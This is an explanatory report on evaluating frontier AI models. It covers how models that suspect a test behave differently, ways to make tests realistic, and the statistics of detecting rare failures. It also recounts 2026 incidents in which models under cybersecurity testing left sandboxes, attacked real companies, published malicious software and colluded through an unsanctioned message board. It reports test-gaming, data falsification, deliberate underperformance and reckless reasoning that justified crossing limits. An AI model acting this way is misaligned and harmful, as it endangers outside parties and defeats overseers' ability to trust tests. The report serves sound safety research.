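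The evidence is strongest that a model may help a malicious user more readily when it doesn't think it is being tested. There is much weaker evidence that these models hide a tendency to seek power until a test is over. Steering may also change more than the model's awareness of being tested, and those other changes might themselves cause misbehavior.

The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, the rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in the earlier Fable 5.1. The author calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most telling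 in earlier experiments. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave well. Still, the difference between the two versions suggests that developers can't assume a new model will react to tests as the last one did.

The kind of test a model thinks it is in may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to a model treating a request as a test of its capabilities. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to break into a server if it expects a safety test, but do its best if it expects a test of its hacking skill. The paper therefore argues against judging a safety test by how much awareness the testers suppressed.

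Knowing that it is being tested could make a model look worse than it would be in real use. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by preparing malicious contributions to public software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes it correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would act on the real internet. AISI doesn't know whether that explains the attacks. It also can't rely on models to judge correctly,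 since other developers' models had already mistaken parts of the real internet for a simulation.

### Is it the task or the environment?

A model may suspect a test because its environment looks fake or because nobody would normally give it such a task. Souly and colleagues call these environment-driven and task-driven awareness. They could separate the two because they had re-created real sessions of their staff's everyday work in the same sandbox as the sabotage scenarios. The re-created sessions differ from the real ones only in their environment, and from the sabotage scenarios mainly in their task.

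The models' near-chance guesses on the everyday jobs therefore suggest that the environment contained few signs of a test, and that the models recognized the sabotage scenarios by their sensitive work. When the researchers asked about one session at a time, the models again labeled the re-created jobs as tests about as often as the real ones. Improving the environment did make the sabotage scenarios seem somewhat less like tests. Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts from AISI's sandbox less test-like than those from the standard version of Petri, the automated testing tool, 74% of the time. The models also mentioned tests less often in AISI's sandbox.

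Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven awareness may be unavoidable but isn't necessarily a problem. If an AI company asked a model in real use to make its successor less inclined to preserve itself, the model might suspect a test then too, so its behaviour in the sandbox would still be a reasonable guide to its behaviour in real use. This argument holds only while such requests are equally unusual in tests and in real use. Once a company uses models for this work every day, the models may stop suspecting a test in real use but still suspect one in the old test scenarios.

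AISI's figures also depend on whether one counts all attempts or only the final versions. The program running the test could rewind when the model voiced suspicion, so the model voices less suspicion in the final versions than across all attempts. Reporting only the final versions would make the scenarios look more convincing than they were.

### Two ways to make a test more realistic

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to improve both the events in a simulated test and the software around the model. To measure realism, they showed the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the test transcript, so 50% would mean that it can't tell the two apart.

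Their first method, critique refinement, uses extra computing power at every step of the simulation. The model running the test drafts its next message or tool result, and a copy of the tested model criticises the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use. The first model then rewrites it, and another copy of the tested model picks the more convincing version. In the main experiment, four drafts went through two rounds of this before being compared in a knockout. For the refund assistant, the critic might point out that a simulated customer gives her order number, purchase date and complaint in one perfectly punctuated message, and the next draft might just be "kettle broken, want money back".

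The second method runs the tested model inside the coding software that customers use, which is Claude Code for Claude models and the equivalents from OpenAI and Google for theirs. The system prompt, tool descriptions and automatic reminders are therefore the real ones. The test program intercepts the messages going to and from the model. The researchers call this the Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness (DISH).

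| Model tested | Win rate with critique refinement (up to 149 scenarios) | Win rate with the real coding software (24 coding scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not in this experiment | 1% → 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Both methods helped, but every model except Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini still ranked the real transcript higher in over 90% of comparisons. With the real coding software, only Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 made statistically significant gains. Combining that software with a version of critique refinement gave the best coding results for all five models, including 9% for GPT-5.5. The software alone didn't reduce stated awareness, but adding refinement did, most of all for Opus 4.7, whose score fell from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

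Many of these tests may not be able to reach a win rate of 50%. The real transcripts in the main comparison were WildChat conversations, mostly everyday chat, so a scenario about sabotage would stand out however well the testers simulated it. To remove that difference, the researchers re-created 50 real Claude Code sessions from their opening messages and compared each with the original. The better of the two methods still left the win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. AISI had come much closer to 50% with the models of 2025. The two studies used different simulations, which may explain the gap, but newer models may also be better at noticing an artificial environment.

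Critique refinement also takes a lot of computing power. With a similar amount, the researchers could let the testing model run for 235 turns instead of 30 and try several lines of attack. These longer tests provoked more worrying behaviour but were less realistic. On Sonnet 4.6, even their most realistic attempts had a win rate of only 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios. The longer tests are probably the better choice when the main aim is to find failures, while refinement makes more sense for checking whether good behaviour is genuine.

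Making a test more realistic can also change what it measures. With GPT-5.5 as the critic, the score for how closely the test followed its intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5 was a poor critic for this purpose, since only about 9% of its comments took the scenario's specific goal into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's.

Worrying behaviour increased in the more realistic tests for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini, but decreased for GPT-5.5. The situations had changed as well, so these differences don't directly measure how much awareness had been distorting the results. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 often scored badly for drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, when it found evidence of wrongdoing and had no human to turn to. The realistic tests offered more normal ways to report a problem, and GPT-5.5 used them. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blunt requests for harmful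 help, but went along with similar harm when it appeared gradually in routine work. This finding is useful whether or not Sonnet 4.6 recognised either test.

Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge another drawback, which is that the tested model helps write its own test. It could in principle give misleading advice to improve its results. They saw no sign of this in the model's reasoning, but they didn't investigate it specifically.

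### Does awareness invalidate safety tests?

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it can pass every test and still cause harm after release. Apollo considered this possibility when testing Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra often showed awareness of being tested and the testers had only three days.

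*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* applies the argument to another OpenAI test, in which agents worked on extremely difficult hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a vulnerable service planted nearby. At the maximum reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the service in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The critic infers that Astra had recognised the test, because it reasoned about its grading in at least half the runs. This weakens OpenAI's result, but less than the critic suggests. Much of that reasoning seems to have been about whether the problem was deliberately impossible, which a model can suspect without noticing that the service is a trap. Sol reasoned about how the trap had been built and still attacked often, so awareness doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though the two models may have reacted to it differently.

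A high recognition rate can sound worse than it is, because some tests, such as competition maths problems, are easy to recognise and there is no harm in a model doing so. Williams and colleagues found that the model recognised nearly all of their capability tests as tests, but its reasoning in them never mentioned being in an alignment test. Their monitors judged that awareness influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. Awareness casts the most doubt on the results of those alignment tests.

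A test can show what a model is able to do even if the model recognises that it is being tested. If Astra writes working malicious code in a simulation, it can write malicious code, whether or not it believed the situation was real. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model might deliberately do badly. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers told it to. Showing that a model can do something also doesn't settle whether it would choose to do it in real use, which is what an alignment test is for.

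A comparison between two versions of a model may still be valid if both are about equally aware of being tested, but Astra and Sol were not. OpenAI therefore repeated its comparison of the two models on coding tasks, using only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning had shown awareness. Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on these tasks, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but unstated awareness might, particularly as Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did.

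Developers could learn more by measuring the effect of awareness as well as its frequency. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In 43% of Anthropic's automated alignment tests of Mythos 5.2, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. These figures are closer to a measure of changed behaviour than a count of suspicious remarks would be.

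The shop could answer that question cheaply for its own assistant by running the same 400 refund messages twice, once with Test Customer and order 12345, and once with ordinary names and realistic order numbers. If the assistant refuses 30 invalid claims in the first run and only 22 of the same claims in the second, the shop should rely on the second result and replace its obviously fake data. If the decisions are the same, the shop has less reason to worry about whether the assistant noticed the test.

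## How rare a failure can testing find?

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in N conversations, a developer has to test about 3N conversations chosen at random. This is easy for common failures but usually impractical for the rarest ones, because a popular service may handle more conversations in a day than anyone can test before release. Developers can also search for rarer failures deliberately, test more of the risky conversations, or extrapolate from near misses, but these methods need extra assumptions.

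### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model gives disastrous advice once in every ten million conversations, and its developer tests it on one million. If conversations are independent and each fails with probability p, all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore about 1 − e^(−np). Here np is 0.1, so the developer has a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure. If the service then handles 100 million conversations a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

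The developer can use the same formula to put an upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the failure rate p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

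| Conversations tested | Chance of seeing the one-in-ten-million failure | Upper bound if the test is clean | Failures a day at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.004% | 7,500 per million | 750,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 300 per million | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 3 per million | 300 |
| 10 million | 63% | 0.3 per million | 30 |
| 30 million | 95% | 0.1 per million | 10 |

One failure may also be too few for anyone to notice. Williams and colleagues assumed that their auditor needs ten examples. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. In their sample of about 700,000 replies, a behaviour meets that standard if it occurs about 20 times on average, or 2.9 times per 100,000. The rule of three would have given 0.43 per 100,000, so the more cautious assumptions raised the threshold nearly sevenfold.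 OpenAI puts the lower limit for measuring behaviour by replay at about 1 in 200,000 messages, which is still 50 times as frequent as the failure in the example.

### When most alarms are false

People can't read a million conversations, so another model usually grades them. Suppose a failure occurs in 3 of every 100,000 conversations, and the grader catches 90% of real failures but also flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations there are 30 failures, and the grader catches 27. It also flags about 1,000 harmless conversations, so only 27 of its 1,027 flags, or 2.6%, are real. If the failure occurred once in ten million conversations, a day's traffic of 100 million would produce nine correct flags and 100,000 false ones.

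Pinterest has this problem when it estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that when violations are rare, false alarms distort the estimate more than missed cases do. Missing 10% of violations makes the estimate about 10% too low, whereas false alarms can make it twice as high or more. The team therefore writes the grader's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms, while requiring the grader to catch a minimum share of violations.

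A standard formula corrects for both kinds of mistake:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (0.1027% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) gives the true rate of 3 in 100,000. But the result is sensitive to small changes in the false-alarm rate. With 0.099% instead of 0.1%, the estimate rises to 4.1 in 100,000, and with 0.11% it is negative. Having people check all 1,027 flags is more practical.

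OpenAI's graders must raise far fewer false alarms than the one in the example. They flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000 for self-harm when GPT-5.4 was in use, so their false-alarm rate on that traffic can't have been much higher than that. The flag rate doesn't show how many of the flags were correct. A forecast that matches the later rate doesn't show this either, because the same grader produced both figures.

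A grader that misses most failures gives falsely reassuring results. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies graders of agents that carry out transactions, points out that no correction can recover the true failure rate when the grader flags nothing. If a grader catches only a fifth of failures and flags none in n conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 15/n, instead of the 3/n for a grader that catches every failure.

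### When real use differs from the test

The rule of three assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of the conversations the model will have. Attackers deliberately break that assumption. Someone who finds the wording that triggers the one-in-ten-million failure can reuse it and post it online, and thousands of people may copy it the same day. The assumption also fails when people start using the model in a new way. If the refund shop starts accepting photographs, a million old text conversations will contain none, so for this new use n is zero and the test sets no upper bound on the failure rate.

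The trials also have to be independent. The shop could get a million results by running each of its 400 messages 2,500 times, but it still wouldn't know how the model handles a customer whose problem isn't among the 400.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured what repeating and rewording questions each reveal. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of answers that are correct. A stricter score estimates the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. It is the product of the four questions' pass^4 scores, the measure of repeated success that Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench.

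A single mistake can greatly reduce the stricter score. A model that gets 23 of 24 answers in a family right scores 95.8% on single tries. But the question with five correct answers out of six has a pass^4 of 5/15, so the whole family scores 33%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter score, which requires every answer to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter score, partly because it refused some harmless questions.

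As with GPT-4o on the τ-bench shop tasks, Astra's mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. If the mistakes had been independent, Astra's stricter score would have been only about 0.978^16, or 70%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter score came from questions a model never answered correctly, and half from questions it sometimes answered correctly. Testers can find intermittent failures by repeating questions, but they need new questions to find more of the consistent ones.

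The new questions needn't be very different. In most of the families where the 12 best models made any mistakes, they made them on only one of the four questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so a test using only one of the other three would have missed a widespread weakness. These scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, though, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

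Repetition matters more when the user wants the model to fail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 tries. Rewording a request could also make a harmful answer more likely, even without any attempt to trick the model. The researchers estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes less than once in a million tries, but 19% of the time for the worst of 25 paraphrases.

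### Searching for failures

Adversarial search can find failures that random testing would almost certainly miss, but like other red teaming, it doesn't show how often they would occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in practice, and can miss common ones by trying the wrong kind of attack. A developer should probably still fix any failure it finds this way, but repeating the search after every update costs money.

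Some search methods can also estimate the probability of a failure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts and keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour. They then generate variations that produce behaviour at least as extreme, and repeat. Suppose each round keeps the worst tenth and, after three rounds, 20% of the prompts cause the failure. The estimated probability that a random starting prompt causes it is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000.

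Eshra and colleagues used this method to study excessively long or repetitive answers, sometimes with as few as 200 trials. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so they could also test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessive length. A program builds the prompts from random numbers, though, and they look nothing like a customer's messages. The probabilities are useful for comparing models, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

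### Testing more of the risky conversations

A developer who knows where a failure is likely can test more conversations of that kind and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is about mixing medicines, and nine of the ten disasters a day happen in those conversations. A random sample of a million would include only about 1,000 conversations about mixing medicines. The developer instead tests 500,000 of them, collected over five days, and 500,000 other conversations.

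The first group will contain about 45 failures, and the second will probably contain none. Medicines come up in 0.1% of real conversations, so the estimated overall rate is 45/500,000 × 0.001, or 0.9 in ten million. This is close to the true rate of 1 in ten million. If the developer had chosen conversations at random, the test would probably have found no failures.

The estimate for the other conversations is much weaker. If 500,000 of them produce no failures, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 60 in ten million. A random sample of a million conversations with no failures would have given an upper bound of 30 in ten million. By concentrating on medicines, the developer has learned a lot about the danger it expected and less about unexpected ones. A single failure among the other conversations would raise the overall estimate from 0.9 to about 21 in ten million, because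 each one tested represents so many others.

Pinterest has used a version of this method every day for more than a year. Software gives each post a risk score, and posts with higher scores and more views are more likely to be sampled. Dobi and colleagues then weight each sampled post by one divided by its chance of selection. Because every post has some chance of selection, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for future replays of ChatGPT conversations, but warn that it wouldn't find failures that old conversations can't trigger.

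Researchers can also apply the idea to a model's answers. Angell and colleagues steered a model to give harmful answers more often, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and the original was a thousand times less likely to write each of them, the estimated probability is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

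Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained the model instead and estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. They used two small models and events they could check independently, such as whether particular words or word fragments appeared. Both methods require the model's weights and estimate the risk of one prompt at a time, so a developer would still need to know which prompts people will send.

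### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to forecast failures that hadn't appeared in testing. They use "elicitation probability" to mean the chance that a request produces a harmful answer, which exists even if the model nearly always refuses. A request with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is a near miss, and the worst near misses in a small sample may indicate how likely the worst request in a larger sample is to produce a harmful answer.

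The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the sample. It plots them against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher, fits a straight line, and extends the line to rarer requests. The straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst 1% of requests each have at least a 0.01% chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst 0.1% each have at least a 0.1% chance. Then −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more falls of a quarter give 3.9, so the worst request in 100,000 should have about a 2% chance.

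To test this, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores other ways of giving the same instructions.

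Angell and colleagues later tested a related forecast using their estimates for all harmful answers. They used 30% of 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the researchers had split the paraphrases at random, so most of those in the second group closely resembled some in the first.

The method did worse on messages from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used it to forecast, for WildChat messages marked as toxic, the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, they used 250 messages to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

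A forecast can be too low in this way if the probabilities of the worst requests rise faster than the straight line, or if real use includes a rare and dangerous kind of request that is missing from the sample. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) recommends checking whether a related kind of estimate fits the data and stays stable when the researcher changes how many extreme results to include. Such checks can expose a bad fit, but not a missing kind of request.

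Jones and colleagues didn't test the method on attackers who adapt to the model or on new uses. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting the worst in ten million requests from a sample of a thousand would take four. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method can succeed if a model's behaviour on common requests reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. They propose training the model to fail more predictably. In two simplified settings, a game about keeping a password secret and a grid with hidden traps, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60.

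## What happens when a test environment is not sealed?

If testers leave a sandbox connected to the internet, a model can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all reported that models under test had acted against real organisations. The worst cases came from cybersecurity exercises, which measure how dangerous a model's hacking skills are. In the usual format, called capture the flag, testers hide secret text on a simulated network and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. To find out what the model itself can do, they normally switch off the safeguards that stop released products from hacking, which leaves only the sandbox to protect outsiders.

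### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic has found four incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It described three of them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the fourth came to light in August. An outside company, Irregular, had built all the exercises. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the secret text they had to find. The prompts also said that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines online, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. Axios corrected its report, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, to make that clear.

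| Model | What went wrong with the exercise | What happened to outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | It took control of an outside machine and read one person's private information | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | It copied user records from the company's live service and, in one run, deleted an account | The service stopped responding |
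| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model found a plausible route to the secret text through a public software registry | It published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another attempt |

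In July Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 case the most serious because of the data the model had reached. By September it was more worried about the Mythos 5 case because of how the model had behaved. Luck partly limited the damage in that case. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it. The registry removed the package within an hour, but anyone could have downloaded it before then.

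Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching could have stopped any of them, but nobody was watching. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one of its own on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began to review 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have got online. By the next day it had found three incidents.

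The review relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and it missed a set from test runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set included the Opus 4.6 incident, which had gone unnoticed since it happened in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but four is a small number for judging how much a search misses, especially since those cases prompted it.

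Milder cases emerged in October. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. Anthropic called the impact minimal in its October report, though some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

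### From operational failure to misalignment

In its first explanation, on 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. The harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic had told the models they were offline, and the models often wrote in their reasoning that the real systems were part of a simulation. The newest of the three models had also stopped on its own, which gave the company "cautious optimism".

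A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and the models' behaviour. The full assessment, published on 9 September, found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic calls these biased reasoning and recklessness. It also admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they wrote.

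To see whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet, researchers showed each tool result from its run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly treated only 1% that way. Part of the gap arose because the researchers asked the fresh copies directly, and models often don't mention such things unless asked. But that doesn't explain all of it, because after 72% of its actions in the original run, the model described what it saw as part of the simulation.

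The researchers also rewound the transcript to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious software. They edited the preceding results to make the environment look more real, then let the model continue. It wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%, much as before. This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

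When a line in the results showed unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

Other evidence about what Mythos 5 believed is weaker. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers presented their question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal activity found signs that it considered the environment real in 44 of the 234 actions where it called the environment simulated in its reasoning. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers their results inconclusive.

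The original explanation fits Opus 4.7 better. It knew it had reached a real company but usually said, when asked, that it had permission to be there. Making the company look more real had no effect. When researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of continuations in which the model touched the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%, and in most of the remaining cases it only read data. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero. Opus 4.7 was still reckless, because it almost never questioned whether it had permission until somebody asked.

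The later experiments also undermine the most hopeful part of the July account, where one good outcome had looked like evidence that newer models were safer. When researchers replayed the internal research model's run from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later, since it would have had many more chances, but Anthropic can't tell.

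Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training, but it regrets its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained only one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that an impossible task was impossible. The other version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable. People's preference for a model also outweighed a weak warning sign in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

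Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that made the models. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks. It had published no findings on them by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's opinion of a different document and is based on that document alone.

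### Re-creating the incidents in a simulation

A few transcripts can't show how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. In one, an automated auditor gave the model a hacking exercise on a realistic but fake internet. The model could solve it only by going outside the exercise's stated limits. A run counted as severely harmful if the model did something like fake an identity, plant malicious software, deceive a person or break into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

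Another set of tasks came from ordinary programming and data work. The model couldn't finish them without probing or breaking out of its simulated sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
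| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's newest models did much better than Mythos 5, as the company emphasises. But in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, whose relatives or earlier versions had attacked real organisations. The small differences may be due to chance, and Anthropic doubts that the tests can rank its models precisely. The second column is better evidence of progress. It also shows that models try to cross boundaries in work unrelated to hacking.

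The main flaw in the hacking exercise is that the environment is fake, so a model that says so is right. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated something as fake in its reasoning. In 76% of those runs it considered the whole environment simulated, and in the other 24% it thought the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after writing that the environment was a simulation. The models might have stopped on the real internet. The auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the 82% figure is not a forecast for real use.

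The results are still informative, because leaving the stated limits was wrong whether or not the surroundings were real. The real incidents also show how dangerous it is to rely on a model's judgement that nothing around it is real. The newer models caused severe harm less often than Mythos 5 even when they concluded that they were in a simulation, so their improvement didn't come only from suspecting one less often.

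### OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to be isolated, but in July its models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how their test was scored. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

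AISI deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they could do if misused, according to its *Incident Report*. In late July, models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026).

Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable because the rate from Anthropic's review covers many models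 and exercises and counts only successful intrusions, while the AISI rate covers two challenges with the internet switched on and includes failed attempts. Neither rate measures how often a model would attack outsiders in ordinary use.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties. It also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

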